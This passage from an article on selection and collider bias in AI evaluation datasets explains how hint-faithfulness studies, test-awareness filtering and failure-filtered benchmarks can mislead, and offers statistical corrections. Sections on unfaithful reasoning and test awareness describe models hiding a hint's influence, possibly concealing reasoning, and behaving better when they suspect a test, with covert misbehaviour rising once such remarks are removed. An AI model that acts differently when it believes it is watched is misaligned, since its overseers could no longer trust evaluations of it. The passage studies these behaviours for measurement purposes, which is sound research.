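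How often a model follows a hint without acknowledging it depends both on these rates and on how often it follows hints at all. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of the hints that changed its answer, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3%. But Qwen switched to the hinted answer in 44.6% of its runs with a hint, compared with 22.4% for Seed. Multiplying each model's switching rate by its share of unacknowledged switches shows that both switched without acknowledging the hint in roughly 14% of those runs. A reader of the written reasoning would therefore miss a hint's influence about equally often with either model, although Qwen looks much more faithful by the usual measure.

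Comparing different hints within the restricted data is riskier. A switch depends on both how forceful the hint is and how sure the model was of its original answer, so it is a collider. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns mild and forceful hints to 4,000 questions, and the model is unsure about half of the questions in each group:

| Hint and question | Number | Switches to the hint |
|---|---|---|
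| Mild hint, model sure | 1,000 | 50 |
| Mild hint, model unsure | 1,000 | 400 |
| Forceful hint, model sure | 1,000 | 500 |
| Forceful hint, model unsure | 1,000 | 800 |

Among the switched answers, the model had been unsure in 89% of the cases with a mild hint and 62% of those with a forceful one. Suppose it acknowledges 80% of the hints that overturn an answer it was sure of and 40% of the others, however forceful the hint. The researcher would find that it acknowledges 44% of the mild hints it followed and 55% of the forceful ones. Even if the hints were assigned at random, forceful hints would appear to make the model more open, although force has no effect on acknowledgement among switched answers with the same initial certainty.

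Young's comparison of hint types has the same weakness. Hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key caused 3,232 switches, and the models acknowledged the hint in 79% of them. Hints that claimed the model had given this answer before caused 650 switches, and the models acknowledged the hint in 36%. The models may be more open about one kind of hint, but the two percentages also come from different mixtures of questions and models. Young gave every model the same questions with each hint, so someone could check whether the difference remains in cases where both hints changed the same model's answer to the same question.

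The measured acknowledgment rate also depends on the judge that reads the reasoning. An automated method that looked for keywords before consulting other models gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the judge, more explicit hints and changes to the model may explain the difference. More explicit hints could also have changed which answers switched.

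### Reducing the selection on hint use

The AI evaluation group METR raised a related concern in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) about keeping only the runs in which a model uses a clue. A model might be more likely to use a clue when it can understand the clue without writing anything down. It might also use clues mainly when it is behaving in other ways its developers would dislike, such as concealing its reasoning. In either case, the model would look less faithful in the remaining runs than it would if it used every clue.

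METR therefore wrote a prompt that strongly urged models to use the clues and kept only clues that a Claude model used at least 95% of the time. For Qwen models, the minimum was 60–70%. If a model uses a clue in nearly every run, dropping the few other runs can hardly change the result. The drawback is that the results describe models given an unusual instruction and clues they reliably follow.

A changed answer also does not prove that the model used the clue, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without any clue, it got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If a correct clue had been present, a researcher could have mistaken these 16 changes for clue use. To avoid this, METR used hard maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that the model had failed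 in all ten attempts without a clue. METR applied this failure filter so that a right answer would almost certainly have come from the clue.

Many of METR's clues required calculation, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding a number. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three where a model may have hidden both the clue and the steps. The simple hints METR copied from earlier studies could be used without written reasoning. Low acknowledgment rates for simple hints are therefore weak evidence of whether models can hide reasoning that takes many steps.

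### Dropping transcripts that mention a test

Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test. If they then behave better than they otherwise would, the results may not apply to ordinary use. Researchers could drop the transcripts that mention a test and analyse the rest, but they more often report how common such remarks are. We therefore mostly have to use a causal graph to work out how dropping the transcripts would affect the results.

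Suppose a model suspects a test in 400 of 1,000 transcripts. It misbehaves in 5% of those and 20% of the others, or 14% overall. If it mentions its suspicion in half of the 400, dropping those 200 transcripts raises the measured rate to about 16%. This is still below the 20% expected in ordinary use, where the model has no such suspicion, because it silently suspects a test in a quarter of the remaining transcripts. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of transcripts when 20% mention a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise warns that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware.

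A remark about being tested is a collider because it depends on both whether the model suspects a test and how readily it writes its suspicions down. Suppose two models suspect tests equally often and behave identically, with the rates just given, but the first writes down 90% of its suspicions and the second 10%. After a researcher drops the transcripts with remarks, the first model has a misbehavior rate of 19% and the second 14%. The first model looks worse only because the exclusion removed more of the transcripts in which it behaved well.

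The effect of dropping transcripts with such remarks also depends on what the remarks say. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. In one model, Qwen3-32B, compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher after the remarks about ability, so dropping both kinds could raise or lower the measured compliance rate, depending on how common each is. When tested with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, Beam sometimes writes that the user is attempting one, and its developers think this may help it resist. Dropping those transcripts could remove many successful defenses and make the model look easier to attack.

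The result also depends on how researchers detect the remarks. *Value Leakage* (2026) tells its automated judge to flag doubtful cases and to count comments about a simulated environment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tells its judge to ignore ordinary caution unless the model links it to a test, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Researchers who filtered the same data with each judge could drop quite different transcripts.

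Editing the reasoning avoids some of these problems, because researchers can compare the same scenarios with and without a remark. In the same talk, Hobbhahn describes an experiment where removing remarks about a test from a model's reasoning increased covert misbehavior, and inserting them reduced it. But the suspicion may remain after the remarks are removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to behave differently in tests and found that part of the difference remained after they removed every remark they could detect.

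## How to detect selection bias in an evaluation dataset

An analyst cannot tell from the retained set alone whether its associations also hold in the pool. In the example of 10,000 items, hard items in the retained set have fewer wrong keys, even though difficulty and wrong keys were unrelated in the pool. Five checks can help: drawing a causal graph, comparing the retained set with the pool, using negative controls, changing the filter, and rerunning the filter on data with checked keys. Most of these checks require the rejected items and the filter model's answers, which the builder has to save when filtering.

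### Draw the graph

The graph should have a point for each relevant property of the items, recorded or not, and a point labelled "kept". The analyst then lists the paths between each pair of properties, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A collider blocks a path unless someone selects on it or on one of its effects, so keeping only some items opens every path whose colliders are all either "kept" or causes of "kept".

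For a failure filter, the graph might have these arrows:

- topic → difficulty → failure
- writer → wrong key → failure
- failure → kept

Filtering opens the path between difficulty and wrong answer keys. It also opens the longer path from topic to writer, so some writers may seem to prefer certain topics even if they chose topics at random. If the writer also affected difficulty, difficulty and wrong answer keys would already be related in the unfiltered pool. The analyst should list such associations separately, because the filter did not create them.

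*Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* (Gkatzionis, Davey Smith and Tilling, 2026) traces paths this way for genetic studies. Suppose a gene affects body weight, weight affects whether people join a study, and an unrecorded trait affects both weight and a disease. Among participants, the path gene → weight ← trait → disease is open, so the gene can seem related to the disease even if weight does not cause it.

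An ordinary causal graph cannot represent every kind of selection bias. For example, if a prompt helps models more on hard items, its average benefit will be larger in a retained set with many hard items, even without collider bias. The graph also doesn't show how large a bias is, and it leaves out any cause that the analyst did not think of.

### Compare the retained set with the pool

The next check is to compare the averages and distributions of recorded properties before and after filtering. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparison of this kind for UK Biobank, a large British health study. At the time, 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had a record of a coronavirus test. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 were associated with having been tested. The researchers warn that collider bias alone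 could make any of these 811 seem related to infection among the tested participants.

A close match between the retained set and the pool does not rule out bias. Griffith and colleagues point out that an unrecorded property may have affected selection, or that two properties may have affected it jointly in a way that their separate averages hide. For example, suppose half of a pool's questions are in English and half in Spanish, and the passages they refer to are split the same way, independently of the question's language. A model fails 20% of the items whose question and passage are in the same language and 40% of the others. If the dataset keeps only the failures, half of its questions and half of its passages are still in English, but the odds ratio between question language and passage language has fallen from 1 to 0.25.

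The comparison should therefore include pairs of properties. The bias factor for each pair is its odds ratio in the retained set divided by its odds ratio in the pool. Twenty properties make 190 pairs, and some of their odds ratios will change by chance, so the analyst should start with the pairs identified from the graph.

This check fails for properties that nobody recorded for the rejected items, usually including the accuracy of the answer key. It also cannot detect selection that happened before the pool existed. UK Biobank's participants, for example, were volunteers who did not represent the British population.

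A builder who has lost the rejected items may be able to draw a new sample from the same source. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* describes a similar approach in medicine. The approach uses several control groups and the known distribution of a risk factor in the population to test for a suspected selection bias in patient records.

### Test properties that should be unrelated

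Epidemiologists also look for bias with negative controls, which are variables that should show no association with the exposure or outcome under study unless the data are biased. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a valid control must have no causal connection with the exposure or outcome it is tested against, and it must be subject to the same bias as the variable it replaces.

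Random assignment can guarantee the first condition. Suppose a builder shuffles the answer options in 4,000 history questions and 4,000 physics questions, so that the right answer comes first in a quarter of each. The filter model tends to choose the first option:

| Kind of question | Number | Failure rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, right answer first | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| History, right answer later | 3,000 | 20% | 600 |
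| Physics, right answer first | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Physics, right answer later | 3,000 | 60% | 1,800 |

In the retained set, the right answer comes first in 18% of the physics questions and 8% of the history questions. Before filtering, shuffling had made topic and answer position independent, and the difference is far too large to be chance, so the filter must have created the association.

If topic and position had stayed unrelated, this would have been weak evidence that other properties were unbiased. A filter model that favors no position leaves topic and position unrelated, but its failures can still strongly link difficulty with wrong answer keys. Bots and colleagues add that a control may show no association because the sample is too small or because two biases cancel out. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why the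 control should share the bias in question.

Planted errors would be a better control for wrong keys. Before filtering, the builder changes the keys of a random sample of multiple-choice items to a wrong option, then marks the filter model's saved answers against the changed keys. Because the sample is random, the planted errors are unrelated to difficulty in the pool. Suppose the model fails 10% of the easier items and 60% of the hard ones, each item has four options, and the model's mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong ones. Among the items marked as failures, the odds ratio between difficulty and a planted error would be about 0.14. The builder can then restore the original keys and run the real filter. With natural errors, the question writer and the model may make the same mistake, which this test would miss.

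Gkatzionis and colleagues show that a control can work without affecting selection itself, if it is related to other variables that do. They used sex and natural hair color as controls for 19 traits in UK Biobank and found signs of selection bias in analyses of alcohol consumption, body mass index and education. Drinking cannot change a person's biological sex, so an apparent effect of drinking on sex suggests that the sample is biased. Such controls cannot reveal bias from effects that vary in size between items or people, because the variable being studied has no real effect on the control.

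### Change the filter

If an association depends on which filter the builder used, selection has affected it. In Guo's replays on ImageNet, for example, one benchmark's rule favored small objects and another's removed nearly all of them.

*Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (Li, Sesia et al., 2021) develops this idea into a statistical method. In the paper's example, a school admits students on the sum of their test scores, grades and sports results, which creates a negative association between grades and sporting ability among admitted students. A second school that ignores sport would not create this association. The method therefore looks for associations that appear in every dataset, or "environment", and limits the expected share of false discoveries.

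Li and colleagues prove that consistent associations point to real causes under two main assumptions. The data must include every cause of the outcome, and for each property tested, at least one environment must select its cases without regard to that property. They simulated two schools that each selected students on their grades and 25 of 200 other traits. The method worked when the two schools used mostly different traits. When the traits largely overlapped, the same false associations appeared in both schools, and the method accepted them.

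Failure filters based on different models often select items in similar ways, because most models find many of the same items hard and every failure filter compares an answer with the answer key. A false association between difficulty and wrong keys would therefore probably survive a change of filter model. If the association does change, that is good evidence of selection, but an association that persists may still be false.

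A more informative comparison uses a rule that ignores one of the two properties. For example, a builder could keep the items on which two models give different answers. This rule doesn't use the key, so a mistake in the key cannot affect which items it keeps. If reviewers find that wrong keys are more common among easier items in the failure-filtered set, but equally common among hard and easier items in the disagreement set, the failure filter probably caused the association. Ambiguous questions could complicate this test, because they may have doubtful keys and also make models disagree.

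### Replay the filter on checked data

If people have checked every key in a similar dataset, the builder can run the filter on that dataset and count the items that remain. The counts give the selection probability for each of the four combinations of a right or wrong key with the presence or absence of another recorded property. These probabilities determine the bias factor. Guo's replays did this with ImageNet. The results may not apply to a different pool, as Guo found with CIFAR-10.

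Replaying a failure filter on audited data requires an audit that also covered items the models got right. Many audits, including OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified, covered only items that models had trouble with. Someone who replayed the filter on their data would treat every unchecked answer key as correct.

### The bias from auditing only failures

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. It arises when they confirm the diagnosis of only some patients, and the choice of patients depends on the result of the test they are studying. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans for cancer that has spread. Doctors can biopsy a suspicious spot on a scan, but if there is no spot, they don't know where to biopsy, so they can't check whether the scan missed cancer.

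In an audit of failures, the model's failure corresponds to the scan and human review corresponds to the biopsy. Reviewers who check all 2,355 failures in the 10,000-item example will find 455 of the 500 wrong keys and correctly conclude that 19% of the failed items have a wrong key. But they will miss the 45 wrong keys among the passes, so they cannot tell what share of all the wrong keys they have found.

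In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this bias. It uses the patients whose diagnosis doctors confirmed to estimate how many of the others have the disease, separately for those with positive and negative test results. For an audit that checks every failure, the estimate is

**total wrong keys = wrong keys found among failures + (wrong keys found among checked passes × all passes / checked passes)**

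If reviewers check a random 500 of the 7,645 passes, they can expect to find about three wrong keys. If they find exactly three, they would estimate about 46 wrong keys among all the passes (3 × 7,645 / 500) and 501 in the whole pool.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how much the correction can matter. In their invented example, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. After correction, the estimates are 67 cancers among all the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among all those with normal scans, so the scan detected only an estimated 57%.

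The corrected figure depends heavily on those five cases. If the doctors had found two, the estimate would be 77%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% detection after correction. One missed case among the patients checked would have lowered this to 70%.

The audit of 500 passes has the same weakness. There is about a 5% chance that the reviewers find no wrong keys and conclude that the passes have none. If they find three, the 95% interval for the number of wrong keys among all passes is roughly 10 to 130, so the failures would account for between 78% and 98% of all wrong keys. This estimate is less uncertain than the one in the cervical cancer study because the reviewers have already found 455 wrong keys among the failures.

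The method also assumes that, among items with the same test result, the ones reviewers check are a random sample. If reviewers choose passing items that look suspicious, they will overestimate the number of errors in the passing items they don't check. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data they have, but a dataset builder can make it true by drawing the sample at random. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to extend the method to several screening tests, which is useful for audits based on several filter models.

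### Checking the association with difficulty

Reviewers can partly check the false association between difficulty and wrong keys before they look at any passes. Among the failures, 7.7% of the hard items and 32% of the others have a wrong key. If the builder knows how many items of each kind were in the full pool, reviewers can divide the wrong keys found so far by those totals instead. This gives 4.8% for the hard items (95 of 2,000) and 4.5% for the others (360 of 8,000), so the difference almost disappears.

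This works only because the model fails nearly all items with a wrong key, whether or not they are hard. Suppose instead the model often makes the same mistakes as the writers of hard questions, and so fails only 40% of the hard items with a wrong key. The wrong keys found among its failures would then make up 2% of the hard items in the pool and 4.5% of the others, so hard items would wrongly appear to have fewer wrong keys.

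Reviewers should sample hard and easier passes separately to check for wrong answer keys. In this case, 60 of the 820 hard passes have a wrong key, so a random sample of 250 hard passes would contain about 18 wrong keys. A random sample of 250 easier passes would contain only one or two. A single random sample of 500 from all passes would include only about 53 hard passes, with about four wrong keys among them.

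### Using several models to choose what to check

Reviewers can find more wrong keys by checking every item that at least one of several models fails. With the two independent models from the 10,000-item example, reviewers would miss only about 4 of the 500 wrong keys, but would have to check 3,536 items instead of 2,355. Real models share many mistakes, so reviewers would probably miss more than 4 in practice.

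Vendrow and colleagues used this rule to build their "platinum" benchmarks, cleaned versions of fifteen older ones. They corrected wrong answers and removed badly written questions, including 27 of 300 in SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and 352 of 600 in VQA v2. Their error counts are lower bounds because the rule skips questions where every model's answer matched the answer key. They found no errors in two of the three logic benchmarks, but a random sample of the skipped questions might still have revealed some.

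Another approach ranks items by how suspicious the pattern of answers is. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel did this with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Item response theory uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item. It assumes that the chance of a right answer follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Their version of the curve is

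**P(right) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))**

where a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. With d at 0, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones. If this version fits better, the key may be wrong, and the method flags the item.

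The method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 with the strongest evidence, 95% were mislabelled, leaving aside those where either answer was defensible. Of all 874, 81% were either mislabelled or defensible either way, compared with 3% of unflagged items. A simpler method ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key. It did nearly as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 mislabelled.

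About 710 of the flagged items were mislabelled or a matter of taste. At a rate of 3%, the roughly 18,300 unflagged items would include about 550 more. By this rough estimate, the flags caught a little over half of the problem items, although they were usually right.

However, these verdicts came from another model, GPT-5.4, which read the arguments of models on both sides. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the data hardly changed the ranking, but GPT-5.4 could still make the same mistakes as the other models. Land and Bikel also excluded 1,685 items to which every text-generating model gave the same answer, because such items can't be used to distinguish the models by ability. Most of those answers matched the key, so this method, like the platinum benchmarks, cannot flag a wrong key that every model matches.

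The method can also flag good items. It flagged 6 of the 165 questions it analysed from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions whose answer keys Land and Bikel assumed to be correct. On those six, weaker models guessed almost at random while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong option. A filter that keeps the questions a strong model gets wrong may keep many like these. The method could then mistake difficult questions for mislabelled ones, so its precision may be lower on such a filtered set than on these seven benchmarks.

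A high rate of flags among hard items can come from how the items were built rather than from a failure filter. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, tests whether models can pick the better of two responses. The hard version of each item pairs a very short version of the better response with a long, well-formatted version of the worse one. The audit flagged 32% of the hard chat items and 15% of the easy ones, although both came from the same prompts. Shortening had removed so much detail from many of the better responses that they were no longer better, which made the keys wrong.

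## How to correct the bias, and when correction is impossible

Correcting the bias requires a target population, which is the set of items, conversations or responses that a conclusion should describe. Suppose a developer tests a new model on the 2,355 failed items in the main example. If the developer only wants to know how many of those items the model can solve, the score needs no correction. If the developer wants to know how the model would score on the whole pool of 10,000, its score on the failed items can be badly misleading. If the developer wants to predict how well the model will answer its users' questions, even the whole pool may be the wrong target.

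Collider bias remains even when the retained set is the target. Someone who asks what makes the 2,355 items hard still has to account for the false association between difficulty and wrong keys.

Griffith and colleagues divide correction methods by what researchers know about people outside the sample. UK Biobank participants who had a coronavirus test are a "nested" sample, because researchers also have data on the participants who weren't tested. Hospital patients are usually a "non-nested" sample, because nobody has collected the same data on everyone else. A dataset builder who saved the rejected items has a nested sample and can often correct the bias. An outside analyst who downloads only the retained set has a non-nested sample and can usually only estimate how large the bias might be.

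### Weighting items by their chance of selection

Inverse probability weighting weights each retained item by one divided by its selection probability. An item with a 20% chance of selection counts as five items, because it stands for itself and four similar ones that the builder discarded.

Suppose the builder in the main example keeps all 2,355 failures and a random 20% of the passes. Each failure has a weight of 1 and each pass a weight of 5. On average, this gives:

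| Kind of item | Failures kept | Passes kept | Weighted total | Items in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | 760 | 1,368 | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Hard, correct key | 1,140 | 152 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Not hard, wrong key | 360 | 8 | 400 | 400 |
| Hard, wrong key | 95 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 2,355 | 1,529 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Weighting the 3,884 kept items changes the odds ratio between difficulty and a wrong key from 0.43 to 1, its value in the pool. The weights also correct scores. If a new model gets 40% of the failures and 95% of the passes right, its raw score on the kept items is 62%, but its weighted score is 82%, the same as it would get on the pool.

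Unequal weights reduce precision. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of items is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 10,000² / 40,580, or about 2,460 items instead of 3,884.

The builder in this example set the selection probabilities and so knows them. Researchers who don't know them have to estimate them from recorded properties, and the estimate can leave out something important. Suppose the builder kept only the failures and knows that these include 61.75% of the hard items and 14% of the others, but has no information about the rejected items' keys. Weighting by difficulty alone restores the pool's 2,000 hard items and 8,000 others. But it gives all the hard items one weight and all the others another, whether or not their keys are right, so the odds ratio stays at 0.18. The estimated share of wrong keys rises from 19%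 to 27%, even further from the pool's true share of 5%, because the largest weights go to the easier items, which have the most wrong keys, proportionally, among those kept. Incomplete weights can also help a little, as in Pan and Pan's arithmetic experiment, where weighting by the number of operations closed part of the gap.

Griffith and colleagues describe the same difficulty in UK Biobank. Researchers could use the full cohort to estimate each participant's chance of having a coronavirus test, then weight the tested participants accordingly. But they had no data on symptoms or on how readily people seek medical care, both of which affect testing. They also didn't know which untested participants were infected, so they could account for any effect of infection on testing only by making assumptions they couldn't check. Even with perfect weights, the results would describe only UK Biobank's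 participants, not the British population.

### Items that no weight can restore

Weighting also requires every item in the target population to have some chance of selection. Strict failure filters often violate this requirement. In the first invented example, the filter model answered all 6,400 plain questions correctly, so none of them entered the retained set. Their selection probability is zero, so their weight, one divided by that probability, is undefined, and the retained set has no plain questions to apply a weight to.

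The new model in that example scored 67% on the 3,600 retained questions and would score 88% on the pool. A developer who has only the retained set and the number of discarded questions can tell only that the pool score is between 24%, if the model failed every discarded question, and 88%, if it answered them all correctly.

Correction is easier when every kind of item has some chance of being kept. If the builder in the main example knew all four failure rates, weighting the 2,355 failures by the inverse of those rates (1/0.10, 1/0.60, 1/0.90 and 1/0.95) would bring the odds ratio back to 1. To estimate the rates without partial verification bias, the builder would have to check keys among the passes too. These weights would still not recover a new model's score on the pool, because the easier items that the filter model failed are probably harder for other models than the easier items it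 passed, and so don't represent them fairly.

Keeping very few passes is only slightly better than keeping none. If the builder keeps one pass in a thousand, about eight items represent all 7,645. One wrong key among those eight would count as 1,000 wrong keys, although only 45 of the 7,645 passes have wrong keys.

Weighting also doesn't correct errors in the answer key. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examines a method that saves money by testing a model on a few informative items and then correcting for how they were chosen. The method failed for one model on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The researchers found that 67% of the 136 items on which the model did worst were mislabelled, and the method worked once they removed all 136. Removing the items identified the cause, but it would be a poor general remedy because it also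 discards correctly labelled items that the model gets wrong.

### Keeping every failure and a sample of the passes

Keeping all the failures and a random fifth of the passes uses the same design as a case-control study in medicine, which compares people who have a disease with a sample of people who don't.

In the main example, the filter model fails 1,235 of the 2,000 hard items and 1,120 of the 8,000 others. The odds ratio between difficulty and failure is (1,235 × 6,880) / (1,120 × 765), or 9.9. If the builder keeps a fifth of the passes, 6,880 becomes 1,376 and 765 becomes 153. Both the numerator and the denominator shrink by the same factor, so the odds ratio is still 9.9. The analyst doesn't need weights or the fraction of passes the builder kept.

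Sampling a fifth of the passes loses little precision. If we treat the items as a random draw from a larger pool, the 95% interval for the odds ratio widens from about 8.9 to 11.1 with every pass to about 8.2 to 11.9 with the sample.

This works only for associations with failure itself. The odds ratio between difficulty and a wrong key, which both affect failure, is still biased unless the analyst uses weights. Percentages are also wrong without weights. For example, the filter model fails 62% of the hard items in the pool but 89% of the hard items that the builder keeps.

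The builder must also choose the passes without regard to the property under study. If the builder keeps 30% of the hard passes and 10% of the others, perhaps because the hard ones look more interesting, the odds ratio falls from 9.9 to 3.3.

Red teams could use the same plan. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the model gave 471 bad responses. Saving a random 5% of the good ones would add about 480 conversations, and analysts could then estimate how length and language each affect the odds of failure. With only the failures, they would have to use a case-only design, which assumes that length and language are independent.

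### What the selected data can reveal

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, give a general rule for when researchers can recover P(y given x), the probability of an outcome y among cases with property x, from selected data alone. Without further assumptions, recovery is possible if and only if the causal graph implies that selection and the outcome are independent among cases with the same x.

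For example, let x be a question's topic and y be whether a model fails it. The failure rate within each topic is still correct if a builder keeps all the physics questions and a random tenth of the history questions, but it is too high if the builder keeps questions because the model failed them.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that recovery is impossible in the simplest case by constructing two populations that produce identical selected data. Suppose a model fails half the questions on every topic, and the builder keeps 90% of the failures and 10% of the passes. Failures then make up 90% of the retained set, as they would if the model failed 90% of the questions on every topic and the builder kept a random sample. No one can distinguish the two cases using the retained set alone, however many questions it contains.

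Outside data can break the tie. Let c be something that accounts for the remaining link between selection and the outcome. If researchers know c for the selected cases, and also know how common each value of c is in the population for each x, they can use

**P(y given x) = sum over c of P(y given x, c, kept) × P(c given x)**

Suppose a filter model fails 30% of a pool's history questions, and the builder keeps all of those and a random fifth of the rest. A new model scores 50% on the kept questions that the filter model failed and 90% on the kept questions that it passed. Weighting these scores by the filter model's failure and pass rates in the full pool gives the new model an expected score of 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 90% = 78% on all the history questions. Its raw score on the kept history questions is only 63%. The analyst needs just one number from outside the retained set, the filter model's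 30% failure rate on history. But the correction also requires the retained set to include some questions that the filter model passed, because otherwise nobody can measure the 90%.

A related formula recovers the percentages that case-control sampling distorts. In the main example, 52.4% of the failures and 10% of the sampled passes are hard. If the builder also publishes the filter model's overall failure rate of 23.55%, anyone can calculate the model's failure rate on hard items as 0.524 × 0.2355 / (0.524 × 0.2355 + 0.10 × 0.7645), or 62%.

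Outside data can also help with experiments. Suppose researchers randomly assign two prompts to the kept items, and one prompt raises a new model's score by 10 points on the filter model's failures and by 2 points on its passes. Weighting these gains by the shares of failures and passes in the pool gives an average gain of 3.9 points. Researchers who tested only the failures would report a gain of 10 points.

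All these results depend on the causal graph. If the analyst leaves out an unrecorded property that affects both selection and the outcome, the formulas still produce an answer, but it may be wrong.

### Putting a limit on the bias

An analyst without the rejected items can still ask how strong the selection would have to be to explain a result. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, derive a bound for this purpose. It concerns a risk ratio, which is the rate of some outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. Suppose an unrecorded factor U has led to selection bias, and the observed ratio is higher than the true one. Then

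**observed ratio / true ratio ≤ [a₁ × b₁ / (a₁ + b₁ − 1)] × [a₀ × b₀ / (a₀ + b₀ − 1)]**

The subscript 1 refers to the group with the property of interest and 0 to the group without it:

- a₁ and a₀ are the largest factors by which the outcome's rate differs between values of U in each group.
- b₁ is the largest factor by which any value of U is more common among kept cases than among rejected ones, in the group with the property.
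- b₀ is the largest factor by which any value of U is more common among rejected cases than among kept ones, in the group without it.

If the observed ratio is lower than the true one, the analyst swaps the two groups. The bound assumes that selection is independent of the outcome given the group and U.

Smith and VanderWeele apply it to a study of the Zika virus and microcephaly, a birth defect. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1 but missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. They suppose that access to medical care changes the risk of microcephaly by a factor of up to 2, and set b₁ to 1.7 and b₀ to 1.5. With these values, the bias is at most a factor of 1.51, so the true odds ratio is at least 48.4. To explain the whole association, all four factors would have to be about 16.6, or some would have to be larger.

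For an evaluation example, suppose a new model fails 60% of the translated questions in a retained set and 30% of the others, a ratio of 2. The analyst suspects that unchecked wrong keys explain some of the difference. Suppose a wrong key at most triples the failure rate in either group. Among translated questions, wrong keys are at most twice as common in kept items as in rejected ones. Among the others, correct keys are at most 1.2 times as common in rejected items as in kept ones. The bound is

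**(3 × 2 / 4) × (3 × 1.2 / 3.2) = 1.5 × 1.125 = 1.69**

The true ratio would be at least 2 / 1.69, or 1.18. After a failure filter, the new model is also likely to fail kept items more often than rejected ones in both groups. If it does, only the first bracket applies and the true ratio is at least 1.33.

The result depends heavily on the assumed b₁. A value of 2 would be very optimistic for many failure filters. Among the easier items in the main example, wrong keys are 55 times as common in the failures as in the passes. Setting b₁ to 55 raises the first bracket to 2.9, so selection could explain the entire difference between translated and other questions. U must also cover every reason why the old filter model and the new model fail the same items, and there are many besides wrong keys.

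The bound describes the worst case, so the actual bias may be much smaller. *SelectionBias* (2023) describes software that calculates this bound and several alternatives. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to studies that also misclassify the outcome. It suits benchmarks because a wrong answer key affects selection and also causes graders to misjudge a new model's answers.

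When the retained set is itself the target, a simpler bound requires only two quantities. Smith and VanderWeele use it for the "obesity paradox", in which obese heart patients survive longer than normal-weight patients. In one study, patients whose body mass index was 10 units lower had 1.5 times the risk of death. An unrecorded variable could explain this if it changed the risk of death by a factor of 2.37 and also differed by that factor between obese and normal-weight patients.

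### Searching through possible selection rules

Griffith and colleagues applied another form of sensitivity analysis to a report that smokers were less likely to have COVID-19. About 27% of the general population smoked, compared with 5% of the sample. They assumed that smoking had no effect on infection, then tried many values for how smoking and infection might together affect a person's chance of entering the sample. In 40% of the combinations, selection alone made smoking appear to double or halve the odds of infection. The 40% figure depends on which values they tried, so it is not the probability of such a bias.

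They also describe a study based on a British phone app. Users who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report symptoms of COVID-19. An earlier, smaller version of the data had given an odds ratio above 4. Among users who had been tested for the virus, the association reversed, and the drugs seemed mildly protective. The study's researchers ran a search of this kind and found that non-random participation was enough to explain the association. Such a search can show only that selection might account for a result.

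### Modelling the outcome and the selection together

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed a correction for cases where unrecorded causes affect both selection and the outcome. It has two steps:

1. Use all the items, kept and rejected, to estimate how recorded properties affect the chance of selection. The model is a probit, which gives each item a number g and sets its selection probability to Φ(g), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of g.
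2. For each kept item, calculate λ(g) = φ(g) / Φ(g), where φ(g) is the height of the curve at g. Then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the item's properties and from λ.

The second step works because, under Heckman's assumptions,

**average outcome among kept items = f(x) + ρ × σ × λ(g)**

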